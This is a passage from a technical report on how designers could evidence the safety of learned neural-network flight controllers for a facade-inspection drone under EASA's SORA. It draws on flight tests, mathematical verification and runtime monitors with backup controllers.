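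The fourth test is the most important for an authority. Leaving the motors' delay and limits out of the simulator made the learned controller's error about five times larger, but the conventional controller's only about 30% larger. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. The same simulator flaw can therefore affect a network much more than a PID cascade.

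*Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) compares a neural network controller with model predictive control, which repeatedly solves equations to plan the next few moments of flight, on a real aircraft with tilting rotors. The two controllers were about equally accurate across five target positions. With added weight, the predictive controller's error grew about twice as fast as the network's and reached about 0.4 m. The network took 0.3 ms to calculate a command, while the predictive controller occasionally exceeded its 10 ms limit, and late commands are themselves a safety problem.

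*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) reports the largest advantage for learned control, in simulated turbulence. A network that received an estimate of the wind cut the average horizontal error from 1.32 m to 0.68 m and beat the conventional controller in all 225 paired runs. However, the conventional controller had no integral term, the part of PID control that removes a persistent error, so a steady wind would always hold it off target. An average error of 0.68 m is also large for a drone working 2 m from a wall.

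### Added weight, wind and damaged motors

Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, hung weights on a real 31.5 g Crazyflie. All their networks learned by reinforcement in simulation and commanded thrust and body rates, leaving the inner loop to ordinary PID control. One trained without disturbances and another with random forces and torques. A third received estimates of the outside forces from a second network, which worked them out from the drone's recent movements and motor signals. These were the errors while hovering:

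| Network | No added weight | 7.5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without disturbances | 0.074 m | 0.089 m | 0.101 m | 0.160 m |
| Trained with random disturbances | 0.111 m | Not flown | Not flown | Not flown |
| Given estimates of the disturbance | 0.024 m | 0.028 m | 0.029 m | 0.030 m |

The network trained to withstand disturbances performed worst of the three in calm air. The drone shook so badly under its control that Saj and colleagues judged it unsafe to fly with the heavier loads. The best system kept its networks frozen but corrected its thrust estimate during flight, so it is partly an adaptive controller.

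That system also carried a 4.7 g weight on a thread around a figure-eight path. As the lap time fell from 15 seconds to 3, the error rose from 0.055 m to 0.141 m, and the largest deviation was 0.220 m. Saj and colleagues saw no loss of stability, but they do not say how many flights they used for each measurement.

*Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a Crazyflie and averages ten runs per test. Wind of up to 2.5 m/s added only 0.016 m to the error, and a swinging 5 g load added 0.011 m. These results are good, but the wind was only a light breeze. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so a 12 m/s gust would push on the same surface about 23 times as hard.

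Evidence on damaged motors is thinner. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied how to control a quadcopter after it loses a propeller. In simulation, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, kept 95% of drones flying after a motor lost part of its power, compared with 86% for earlier methods. Whether 95% is good enough depends on how often motors fail. If such a fault occurs once in 2,000 flight hours, then

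$$\frac{1}{2000} \times 0.05 = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

which is well within the SAIL III limit of one per 1,000 hours. With a fault every 20 hours, it would not be.

The closest match to the façade job exists only in simulation. *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments* (2026) models a small quadrotor beside a tall building, with wind from the side, from above or below, or both. The force on the drone changes with its distance from the wall, and uneven forces on the rotors can also twist it. *ProxFly* (2024), which studies drones flying close to each other, warns that learned controllers tend to fit one configuration and so cope poorly when the surrounding airflow changes greatly. RAPTOR did better than that warning suggests. When Eschmann and colleagues accidentally flew two small drones directly beneath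 an 801 g one, the network recovered from the disturbance, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a planned test.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A network trained in simulation can come to depend on the absence of effects that the simulator leaves out. For example, most simulators ignore how nearby surfaces affect airflow and calculate each rotor's thrust as if the drone were in open air. Simulators can also leave out delay. A drone moving at 5 m/s travels 15 cm in 30 ms, so a controller using readings that old may keep correcting an error that no longer exists.

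Batteries and motors also change during use. Saj and colleagues model thrust as proportional to the square of rotor speed, so if a weak battery lowers the top rotor speed by 10%, the maximum thrust falls to $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of its original value. Wear makes the four motors unequal, which would cause errors in Saj and colleagues' estimator because it assumes that all four produce the same thrust from the same signal.

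When that estimator first ran on the real aircraft, it detected forces that weren't there. A correction fitted to only three short flights removed the offset. However, the evidence then applies only to the aircraft that made those flights, and the operator may have to repeat the correction after replacing a motor.

Eschmann and colleagues found that errors in the physical model matter less than commonly believed, since a designer can measure properties such as mass and thrust quite accurately. Differences in the surrounding software, especially delays, caused more trouble. This finding is compatible with the motor test by Kunapuli and colleagues, where the simulator left out an effect entirely instead of getting its size slightly wrong.

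A designer can look for missing effects in stages. *E2E-Fly* (2026) sets out a four-stage process for aligning a simulator with a real quadrotor, and describes an aircraft that supports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment exchanges data with a simulator. These tests expose real delays but can't reveal errors in the airflow, which is still simulated.

### Training ranges as operating limits

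Designers usually respond to the gap with domain randomisation, which means training across many varied simulated aircraft so that the real one looks like one more variation. The ranges they choose are written down and exact, so they could become the starting point for limits in the flight manual. Using RAPTOR's ranges, a designer might translate them like this:

| Range in training | Matching limit in the manual |
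|---|---|
| Thrust-to-weight ratio from 1.5 to 5 | Highest take-off mass and lowest battery charge |
| Motors take 0.03 to 0.1 s to respond when speeding up | Approved motors and propellers |
| A random push, nearly always below 30% of spare thrust | Strongest permitted wind |

The designer has to translate combinations, too. Suppose the façade drone weighs 2.4 kg and produces 48 N of thrust, a ratio of 2.04. A weak battery lowers the ratio to 1.65, and a 0.3 kg camera lowers it to 1.81. Both are within the range. With the camera and the weak battery together, the ratio is

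$$\frac{0.81 \times 48}{2.7 \times 9.81} \approx 1.47$$

and the drone has left the range without breaking either limit. The manual would have to lower the permitted mass as the battery drains, or set both limits for the worst combination.

Training also includes few aircraft with extreme values for several properties at once. If three properties vary independently, only one simulated aircraft in 1,000 falls in the worst tenth for all three, and RAPTOR had 1,000 aircraft in total. Eschmann and colleagues also applied the random push as a force with no twist, while wind beside a wall can both push and twist a drone. The real drones did recover from off-centre blows and mismatched propellers, so the network can handle some twisting, but the training ranges don't show how much.

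Training a network over a range of conditions also doesn't guarantee safe flight within that range. Saj and colleagues trained their shaky network with forces of up to 0.1 N in each direction. The heaviest load adds only 0.077 N, yet the network was unfit to carry it. Conversely, RAPTOR could still fly a simulated drone outside its trained range, with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, although its height error was substantial. A sensible manual would therefore use the smaller of the trained range and the range the designer has confirmed in flight.

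### What SORA accepts

EASA accepts simulation as evidence for several safety objectives, alongside testing, analysis, inspection, design review and operational experience. The designer must justify that the simulated environment is valid. For crew procedures at SAIL III and IV, simulation can replace dedicated flight tests if the operator proves it is representative enough for the purpose. At SAIL V and VI, where procedures need high assurance, the flight tests must cover the complete flight envelope or be shown to be conservative, and the authority or its designated body validates the tests and simulations.

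It is hard to tell which test conditions are conservative for a learned controller. With a PID cascade, an engineer can often argue from the equations that a drone that can handle a strong gust can also handle a weaker one. That argument may fail for a network. Training for strong disturbances made the shaky Crazyflie fly worse in calm air. A designer should therefore test mild and intermediate conditions as well as the extremes.

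Three objectives bear directly on these experiments:

| Objective | SAIL I and II | SAIL III | SAIL IV to VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-envelope protection (OSO 18) | Not required | No single pilot input in normal conditions takes the drone outside its limits or prevents a timely recovery | The same protection against one or more pilot errors, including in abnormal conditions and emergencies |
| Defined environmental conditions (OSO 23) | The designer defines them in the manual and declares that this is done | The designer also has supporting evidence | EASA examines the design |
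| Design for adverse conditions (OSO 24) | Not required | The design limits the effect of the conditions in the manual, and the designer has supporting evidence | The design follows environmental standards that EASA accepts |

Under OSO 18, the flight envelope means the drone's safe limits, such as its highest speed and the loads its structure can bear. EASA addresses failures and development errors in the envelope protection itself under other objectives, including OSO 5. OSO 18 does not apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop.

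For a network like RAPTOR, the pilot's most dangerous input may be a sudden change of target. Eschmann and colleagues explain that if the target velocity jumps, the network's inputs resemble those from an aircraft with impossibly powerful motors or from a world with stronger gravity. The network's memory may then adapt to dynamics the real aircraft doesn't have. They trained the network on smooth, random paths to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that those paths almost never include sudden steps.

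PX4 can create such a sudden change in the target even when the pilot makes no mistake. According to Eschmann and colleagues, if the module receives no new target for 200 ms, it sets the target to the drone's current position and zero velocity. For a drone flying at 5 m/s, the target speed then drops to zero at once. The network did recover when a pilot switched it on at 4.5 m/s, but switching it on first clears its memory. A designer could use a few lines of ordinary code outside the network to limit how fast the target changes, and then test abrupt stick movements and lost messages.

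OSO 23 requires the designer to define the conditions for safe flight, and according to its title these should be measurable. A crew can check a wind limit with a meter but can't easily check a limit on turbulence 30 m up at the corner of a building, so the designer would have to convert the turbulence limit into a practical one, such as a lower wind limit near corners. At SAIL III, a designer who follows EASA's method for OSO 24 has also met OSO 23.

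OSO 24 allows narrow operating limits. For example, EASA says a drone that flies in rain does not have to pass a full waterproofing standard if its manual sets a realistic limit on rain. A designer could limit wind in the same way. Equipment tests alone would not be enough for a learned controller, though, because they show that the flight computer survives heat and vibration, not that the network gives good commands in a gust. EASA does mention controllability, and gives the highest crosswind as an example of a limit to identify.

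The British wording in the CAA's *OSO 24* is more demanding at SAIL III because it requires the drone to "perform as intended" in the conditions its manual defines. A bad command from a working network would clearly breach that requirement. Under EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*, SAIL III designers in the EU declare compliance with methods EASA has published. The notice reproduced by sUAS News also encourages designers to run the controllability tests in prEN 4709-001, a draft European standard.

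### How the experiments measure up

The samples are small. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadrotor with reversible thrust recovered from ten falls out of ten in one test. If the true failure rate were 26%, ten successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

A designer who wanted to show that fewer than one severe gust in 1,000 ends in a loss of control would need about 3,000 gusts without a loss, by the rule of three. Encountering that many in service would take 15,000 flight hours, while producing them with fans in one-minute tests would take 50. The gusts would have to differ in strength, direction and timing, because repeating one gust 3,000 times mostly shows that a frozen network behaves consistently.

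Researchers also choose test conditions for different reasons than an authority would. Eschmann and colleagues avoided pushing the larger quadrotors to their limits for fear of crashes, which is sensible with expensive aircraft. However, this leaves the limits unknown for the sizes most like the façade drone. A Crazyflie weighs about one seventy-fifth as much as a 2.4 kg drone and responds far more quickly, so results from it do not transfer directly.

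Average errors can hide failures, such as the tests that Saj and colleagues marked as too dangerous to fly, which a reader who compared only the measured errors would miss. A claim of "zero crashes" should come with the number of flights and a definition of a crash. If the pilot lets go of the spring-loaded switch because the network is misbehaving, the drone hasn't crashed, but an authority would want to know how often this happened. The designer should write down what counts as a failure before the first test.

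The people who built these controllers also tested them. That is normal in research, and EASA would accept much the same arrangement at SAIL III. RAPTOR is unusually easy to check because Eschmann and colleagues published the code, the training data and the teacher networks. For the price of a drone and some fans, an authority or a cautious contractor could have another team load the same parameter file and try to make the drone crash.

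## Evidence from mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can cover every gust and every starting position within stated limits, which no test campaign can do. Even if another team spends a week trying to make the drone crash and fails, a gust that nobody tried may still crash it. However, a proof requires the designer to describe the drone in equations, and it holds only as far as those equations match the real aircraft.

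Researchers use the word "verified" for several different guarantees. A drone with the weakest guarantee could still fly into a wall, so an authority needs to know exactly what a designer has proved.

### Four guarantees

Let $x_k$ be the drone's state at step $k$ (its position, speed, tilt and so on), $\pi$ the network, and $w_k$ a disturbance such as wind. A model of the aircraft, $f$, gives the next state:

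$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\ \pi(x_k),\ w_k)$$

Local robustness concerns the network alone. Around a chosen state $x_0$, it limits how far the command can move when the input moves by at most $\delta$:

$$\|x - x_0\| \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\pi(x) - \pi(x_0)\| \le \varepsilon$$

A Lipschitz bound extends this to every pair of states in a region by limiting the change in the command to $L$ times the change in state. Both rule out a large jump in the command when a sensor reading is slightly off. But neither involves the aircraft model $f$, so neither can show that the drone stays in the air.

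Reachability brings in the aircraft. Starting from a set of possible states $X_0$, a tool computes sets $X_k$ that contain every state the drone could be in after $k$ steps. It then checks that none of these states lies in the unsafe set $A$:

$$X_k \cap A = \emptyset \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

For the façade drone, $A$ might be the set of positions in which a blade is less than half a metre from the wall. The guarantee ends at step $T$, so a proof over 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each covers five seconds of flight.

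Stability has no time limit. To prove it, the designer looks for a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V\big(f(x, \pi(x), 0)\big) < V(x)$$

If the last two conditions hold for every $x \ne 0$ with $V(x) \le c$, a drone that starts anywhere in that region returns to its target in still air. The region of attraction is the full set of starting states from which the drone returns. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that a poorly chosen $V$ may certify only part of it. Designers can train a second network to serve as $V$. The survey describes work in which this made the certified region 600% larger, in some cases, than with a common conventional controller.

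A barrier function $h$ proves that the drone stays inside a safe set, whether or not it ever settles at the target. The designer makes $h$ non-negative inside the set and negative outside, then shows that no step can cross the boundary:

$$h(x) \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\big(f(x, \pi(x), w)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } w$$

### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks consist of sums and one simple operation, the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them make a tiny controller:

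$$u = \max(0, -x) - \max(0, x)$$

Here $u$ always equals $-x$, so $x + u$ is always zero. Suppose a verifier has to discover this for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ by finding bounds on $x + u$.

The crudest method bounds each term separately. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so $x + u$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. This bound is correct but useless, because the method ignores that all three terms depend on the same $x$. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that interval methods often give vacuous bounds over large regions.

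A better method keeps $x$ in the formulas. Over this range, $\max(0, x)$ lies between the straight lines $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, and a similar pair bounds the other ReLU. Substituting these bounds narrows the range of $x + u$ to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The verifier can then split the problem at $x = 0$. On each side, one ReLU is zero and the other is linear, so $x + u$ is exactly zero.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The tool splits wherever its bounds are too loose, until it has proved the property for every piece or found a state that breaks it. The best tools in the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) were based on branch and bound.

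Splitting also makes exact verification slow. Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper also reports that, in practice, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. The number of state variables causes a separate problem. If a tool has to cut each of a drone's 12 state variables into ten ranges, it has $10^{12}$ boxes to check.

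Errors also build up when the verifier follows a flight over many steps. A tool that stores the possible states as a box must draw a new box around them after each step. If a square set has turned by 45 degrees, the new box is 41% wider. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, think this explains why a rival tool did better than theirs on vehicles that turn.

### A worked example

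Let the façade drone hover beside the wall, and let $x$ be its position error in metres towards or away from the wall. Ten times a second, a network commands a velocity $u$ in metres per second, and the wind pushes the drone by $w$ metres before the next command:

$$x' = x + 0.1u + w$$

A verifier shows that $u$ lies between $-0.8x$ and $-1.2x$ whenever the error is at most 1 m. The network therefore removes between 8% and 12% of the error at each step, which gives

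$$|x'| \le 0.92\,|x| + |w|$$

Suppose the wind never pushes the drone by more than 0.02 m in one step. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

$$|x_k| \le 0.92^k\,|x_0| + 0.25\,(1 - 0.92^k)$$

where 0.25 is $0.02/0.08$. A drone that starts 1 m off target is within 0.30 m after 3.3 seconds and keeps closing in on the 0.25 m limit. If it starts inside that limit, it never leaves.

Most of the guarantees follow from this inequality. The error $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function in still air, and $0.25 - |x|$ is a barrier function in the stated wind. A drone that starts up to 0.5 m off target will be at most 0.36 m off after ten steps, which is a reachability result.

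The proof no longer holds if the push can exceed 0.08 m. At the edge of the region, a push of 0.09 m could take the error to $0.92 + 0.09 = 1.01$ m, where the verifier has established nothing about $u$. The real drone might still recover, but the designer would need other evidence to show that.

To turn this into a wind limit, the designer has to measure how hard the wind pushes. Say tests show that a 6 m/s gust moves the drone by up to 0.02 m per step. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so in this simple model the position margin for a gust of speed $v$ is

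$$m(v) = \frac{0.02\,(v/6)^2}{0.08} = 0.25\left(\frac{v}{6}\right)^2$$

| Strongest gust | Push per step | Position margin | Closest a blade gets to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.25 m | 1.30 m |
| 9 m/s | 0.045 m | 0.56 m | 0.99 m |
| 12 m/s | 0.08 m | 1.00 m | 0.55 m |

The last column assumes that the drone's centre should be 2 m from the wall and that its blades reach 0.45 m from the centre. A designer who wanted nearly a metre of clearance could write a 9 m/s gust limit into the manual.

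The proof also requires a limit on the position sensor's error. If the reading can be wrong by $e$, the margin grows by $e$, and the error that the network receives must still stay within 1 m. In 6 m/s gusts that requires $0.25 + 2e \le 1$, so the proof holds only if the sensor error is at most 0.375 m. Satellite positioning errors between tall buildings are often larger than that, so the proof would not cover a drone that relied on satellite positioning alone.

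### ACAS Xu, the standard test

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, contributed much to the development of verification tools. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about using it on certified flight computers. Engineers therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

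In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. They proved that all 42 networks they tested would never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after almost 110 hours of computing. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table's, and planned to retrain it. A proof tool can be useful to a designer even when a property is false, because it returns a specific situation that violates the property.

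Verification tools now solve these problems routinely. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 186 checks on the same networks and gave each tool 116 seconds per check. Three tools completed all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

Nearly all these properties concern a single piece of advice. To show that the aircraft avoids a collision, the designer also has to model how both aircraft move after the advice, as in a reachability proof. Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

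A safety net uses a more direct method. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, treated the original table as the definition of correct advice. They ran each network on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever the network got it wrong. In use, the system consults the stored exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds none. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X systems:

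| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with three hidden layers of 100 nodes | 9, each with five hidden layers of 100 nodes |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table in every listed situation, however poor the network is, because a worse network only lengthens the list of exceptions. Between listed situations, the system rounds to the nearest one. The horizontal system's listed directions are 9 degrees apart, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof over a continuous range. The table itself must also be correct. Christensen and colleagues caution that the sizes they report do not apply to the real ACAS Xu, which would have about 10,000 times as many situations per network.

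A safety net would not work for the façade drone's flight controller, because there is no table of correct motor commands to check against. Even with such a table, 12 states with 20 values each would produce $4 \times 10^{15}$ situations. Christensen and colleagues measured 20 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor, and at that speed, checking every situation one by one would take about 2,600 years. The method suits a network that makes a small set of decisions from a few inputs, such as when to descend to avoid an approaching helicopter.

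### Verified quadrotor controllers

A standard quadrotor model has 12 states, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Most of the proofs simplify it. A "2D" quadrotor moves only within one vertical plane, which leaves six states. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) proves that such a drone never leaves a certain region around its target. For the full 12-state model, the same method trained a working controller but could only estimate the region.

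Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, come closest to a full quadrotor, with ten states. These are among the main results with their computing times:

| Source | States | Result | Region or duration | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | 6 (2D quadrotor) | Two tools settled all 80 stability checks: 68 held and 12 failed | Randomly chosen rings around the target | Limit of 6 hours for the full set |
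| Akinwande and colleagues | 6 (attitude control only) | Three tools certified the reachable states | 30 steps | 2.4 to 20 seconds |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | 10 | Flight paths converge | Within 10 m, 5 m/s on each axis and 22.5 degrees of tilt | 644 seconds, including training |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 12 | None of six tools certified the reachable states | 50 steps | No result |

The last row is the most relevant to a designer today. Two of the six tools could not handle the 12-state problem, and the other four ended with errors or with bounds too loose to prove anything, so the results do not show whether the controller was safe.

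The ten-state result is impressive for under 11 minutes on a desktop computer, but it promises less than the size of its region suggests. Harapanahalli and colleagues proved contraction, a relative of stability in which any two flight paths approach each other. They measure the gap between the paths with a learned yardstick, which can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to $\sqrt{50}$. In ordinary distance, the guarantee is therefore

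$$\text{gap after } t \text{ seconds} \le \sqrt{50}\; e^{-0.1t} \times \text{gap at the start}$$

The proof allows a drone that starts 5 cm off its path to drift 35 cm away, and the bound takes about 20 seconds to return to 5 cm. The formula applies only while the paths stay well inside the region. For a hovering drone, the simplest check that Harapanahalli and colleagues offer covers starting errors up to about 5.6 cm, because the tilt limit of 0.39 radians, divided by $\sqrt{50}$, is 0.056. Their simulated flights did far better, recovering from starting points all over the region, though some left it on the way.

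The model omits wind and assumes that the drone achieves any commanded rate of tilt immediately, so the proof does not cover the motors or the rate controller. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that the drone stays within the region and to limit the commands to what an aircraft can deliver.

Other proofs cover very little of the flight envelope. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) describes its verified inner region for a quadrotor as negligible. Sampling suggested that the region could extend to a level of up to 0.0019 on the function that defines it, but the verifier ran out of budget beyond 0.0002. Verification took between 110 seconds and an hour for each of the three systems studied. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies a task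 closer to façade inspection, in which a network with two layers of 32 neurons steers a drone around two spherical obstacles. But the paper uses a linear model of the drone, which becomes less accurate as the drone tilts.

RAPTOR would be harder to verify than any of these, despite its small size. The 16 numbers in its memory change during flight, so a proof about the complete system would have to track them alongside the aircraft's 12 states. Proving local robustness for a single step would be much easier, but it would not show whether the drone recovers from a gust.

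### Using a proof in a SORA application

None of SORA's 17 safety objectives mentions mathematical proof. EASA accepts analysis for several of them, so a designer could submit a proof as supporting analysis, with a justification of the model behind it. British guidance comes closest to explicitly encouraging proofs, since it recommends model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, for some software. Outside SORA, EASA's concept paper on machine learning cites formal methods as a promising way to show robustness, according to Christensen and colleagues. They match their safety nets to that paper's objectives.

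For the façade drone, a proof could help in four places:

| Part of SORA | Statement to prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System safety (OSO 5) | The network never tilts the drone past 35 degrees near the wall in a permitted gust | Failed motors, sensors and estimators |
| Envelope protection (OSO 18) | No single pilot input takes the drone past its speed limit | Inputs and conditions missing from the model |
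| Environmental limits (OSO 23 and 24) | The position error stays within 0.56 m in gusts up to 9 m/s | Whether the crew can tell how strong the gusts are |
| Containment | The drone does not leave the operational volume while everything works | Flyaways caused by a failure |

The system safety proof addresses the hardest hazard in the assessment, a bad command from the controller when no component has failed. A designer should first ask whether ordinary code could prevent such a command. If the network commands a tilt, one line of code applied to its output can cap that tilt with more certainty than any proof. A reachability or barrier proof is much more useful when the network commands the motors directly.

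For envelope protection, the designer can treat the pilot's input as another disturbance. In the worked example, the position error can already reach 0.25 m in a 6 m/s gust, so a pilot who suddenly moved the target by more than 0.75 m could push the error outside the proven region. If ordinary code limits how fast the target changes, the designer can include that code in the proof.

Mathematical proof helps containment least, because a runaway drone has often had a failure that the proof assumes won't happen. A proven speed limit could still help justify the smaller ballistic buffer, which assumes the drone leaves its operational volume at about inspection speed.

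SORA measures safety as a rate, whereas a proof holds without exception as long as its assumptions do. The designer can connect the two by estimating how often each assumption fails. Suppose gusts exceed the proven limit once in 5,000 flight hours and the position sensor exceeds its limit once in 2,500. Even if every such event ended in a loss of control, the total would be

$$\frac{1}{5000} + \frac{1}{2500} = 6 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

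which fits within the SAIL III limit of one per 1,000 hours and leaves $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for everything else, including motor failures. This seems the most practical use of a proof under SORA, because the designer can estimate the frequency of strong gusts from weather records.

An authority also has to trust the tool. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or unsupported by a valid counterexample. The overall winner had one such answer, and an early prototype had 955. Rounding is another weakness. Many verifiers treat the controller's arithmetic as exact, but the drone's processor rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues also acknowledged that rounding in their own tool prevented a full guarantee. An authority could reasonably ask the designer to obtain the same result from two independently written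 tools, using the exact parameter file that will be installed on the drone.

### The model and the aircraft

The main objection to this evidence is that a proof is about equations, not the drone itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the requirements for such controllers as defined over the states of a "plant model", where the plant is whatever the controller controls. In the competition's 2D quadrotor problem, the model itself only approximates the equations of motion, using a small neural network so that the tools have fewer kinds of operation to handle.

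A small mismatch between the model and the drone can invalidate a proof. Suppose worn motors and a weak battery halve the façade drone's response, so that $0.1u$ becomes $0.05u$. The factor 0.92 rises to 0.96, the margin in 6 m/s gusts doubles to 0.5 m, and the largest tolerable push halves to 0.04 m, which corresponds to a gust of about 8.5 m/s. The proof no longer supports the 9 m/s limit in the manual, although the parameter file and the mathematics are unchanged.

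The designer can include the model's errors in the proof. After each test flight, the designer compares every measured step with the model's prediction. If the two never differ by more than 0.01 m, the designer adds that amount to the wind's push. At 9 m/s the total is 0.055 m, and the margin grows from 0.56 m to 0.69 m. Akinwande and colleagues' definition of safety already allows for disturbances of this kind. But the 0.01 m limit has to hold throughout the region, including in the steep tilts and strong gusts that a cautious test pilot avoids.

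Conformal prediction, a statistical method, replaces "never" with a stated probability. The designer records the largest model error on each of $n$ flights. If the next flight is drawn from the same conditions, the chance that it exceeds all the earlier ones is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 2,999 flights of 20 minutes each, the designer could expect the error to exceed the bound on no more than one flight in 3,000, or about once in 1,000 hours. The campaign takes 1,000 hours, a third of what EASA asks for at SAIL III, but the result is an average and lacks the 95% confidence behind EASA's 3,000 hours. The drone may not lose control every time the error exceeds the bound, so loss of control could be rarer than this. Unlike RoMA, which uses a normal approximation, the method assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors, but it assumes that future flights resemble past ones.

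The designer can also have the drone check the model's assumptions during flight. With the 0.01 m bound, this check would detect a drone at half its normal response as soon as the network commanded more than 0.2 m/s, because the drone would fall more than 0.01 m short of its predicted position in a single step. The autopilot could then warn the crew or land before the next strong gust. The check requires a position sensor that can reliably resolve a movement of one centimetre in a tenth of a second.

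## Evidence from runtime monitors and flight containment

Checking the model during flight is a simple form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches to a simpler one, or ends the flight, when a limit is near. The network may still give a bad command that nobody foresaw, but the designer now has to prove only that the monitor will detect it in time and that something more dependable can take over.

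### The parts and the standard

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the arrangement to the Simplex architecture, which engineers devised to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adapts the idea to aircraft. The standard dates from 2017, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind the revision.

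On the façade drone, the parts might be:

| Part | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Flies the drone in normal conditions | The neural network |
| Input check | Rejects impossible or inconsistent readings | Code that compares the estimated position with a laser distance to the wall |
| Monitor | Decides whether the drone is too close to a limit | Code that watches tilt, speed and distance |
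| Switch | Passes on the commands of exactly one controller | A few lines of code on a separate processor |
| Backup controller | Keeps the drone within its limits | The PID cascade, with orders to brake and hover |
| Flight termination | Ends the flight if all else fails | A circuit that cuts the motors and releases a parachute |

The designer sets two limits. The system has failed if the drone crosses the outer one, which might be set where a blade is 0.5 m from the wall. When the drone crosses the inner one, perhaps at 1 m, the monitor switches to the backup. ASTM counts the system as working even if the backup can't bring the drone back inside the inner limit, as long as the drone never crosses the outer one.

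The system protects the drone only where the monitor can detect trouble and the backup can deal with it:

$$D_{\text{protected}} = D_{\text{monitor}} \cap D_{\text{backup}}$$

A monitor that detects trouble in a 12 m/s gust is of little use if the cascade can only recover in gusts up to 9 m/s. ASTM requires the designer to determine the conditions in which both detection and recovery work, and to use the system only in those conditions. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers, and ensure that the system detects its own faults.

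The monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires, but the network does not need the usual software records. This helps the designer, because an engineer can read a monitor of a few hundred lines. But ASTM warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

### SORA's containment criteria

EASA does not name the ASTM standard in its containment criteria, but some of the same equipment can help to meet them. For a drone without a tether, the criteria are:

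| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure causes it, or it happens less than once in 1,000 flight hours | As for low | No remote single failure causes it, or it happens less than once in 10,000 hours |
| Action on leaving | The crew or the drone ends the flight immediately | As for low | As for low |
| Ground risk buffer | Normally as wide as the volume is high | Also allows for probable failures, wind, delays and the drone's behaviour when containment activates | As for medium |
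| Leaving the buffer | No requirement | No single failure causes it, and software whose errors could directly cause it follows a recognised standard | As for medium |
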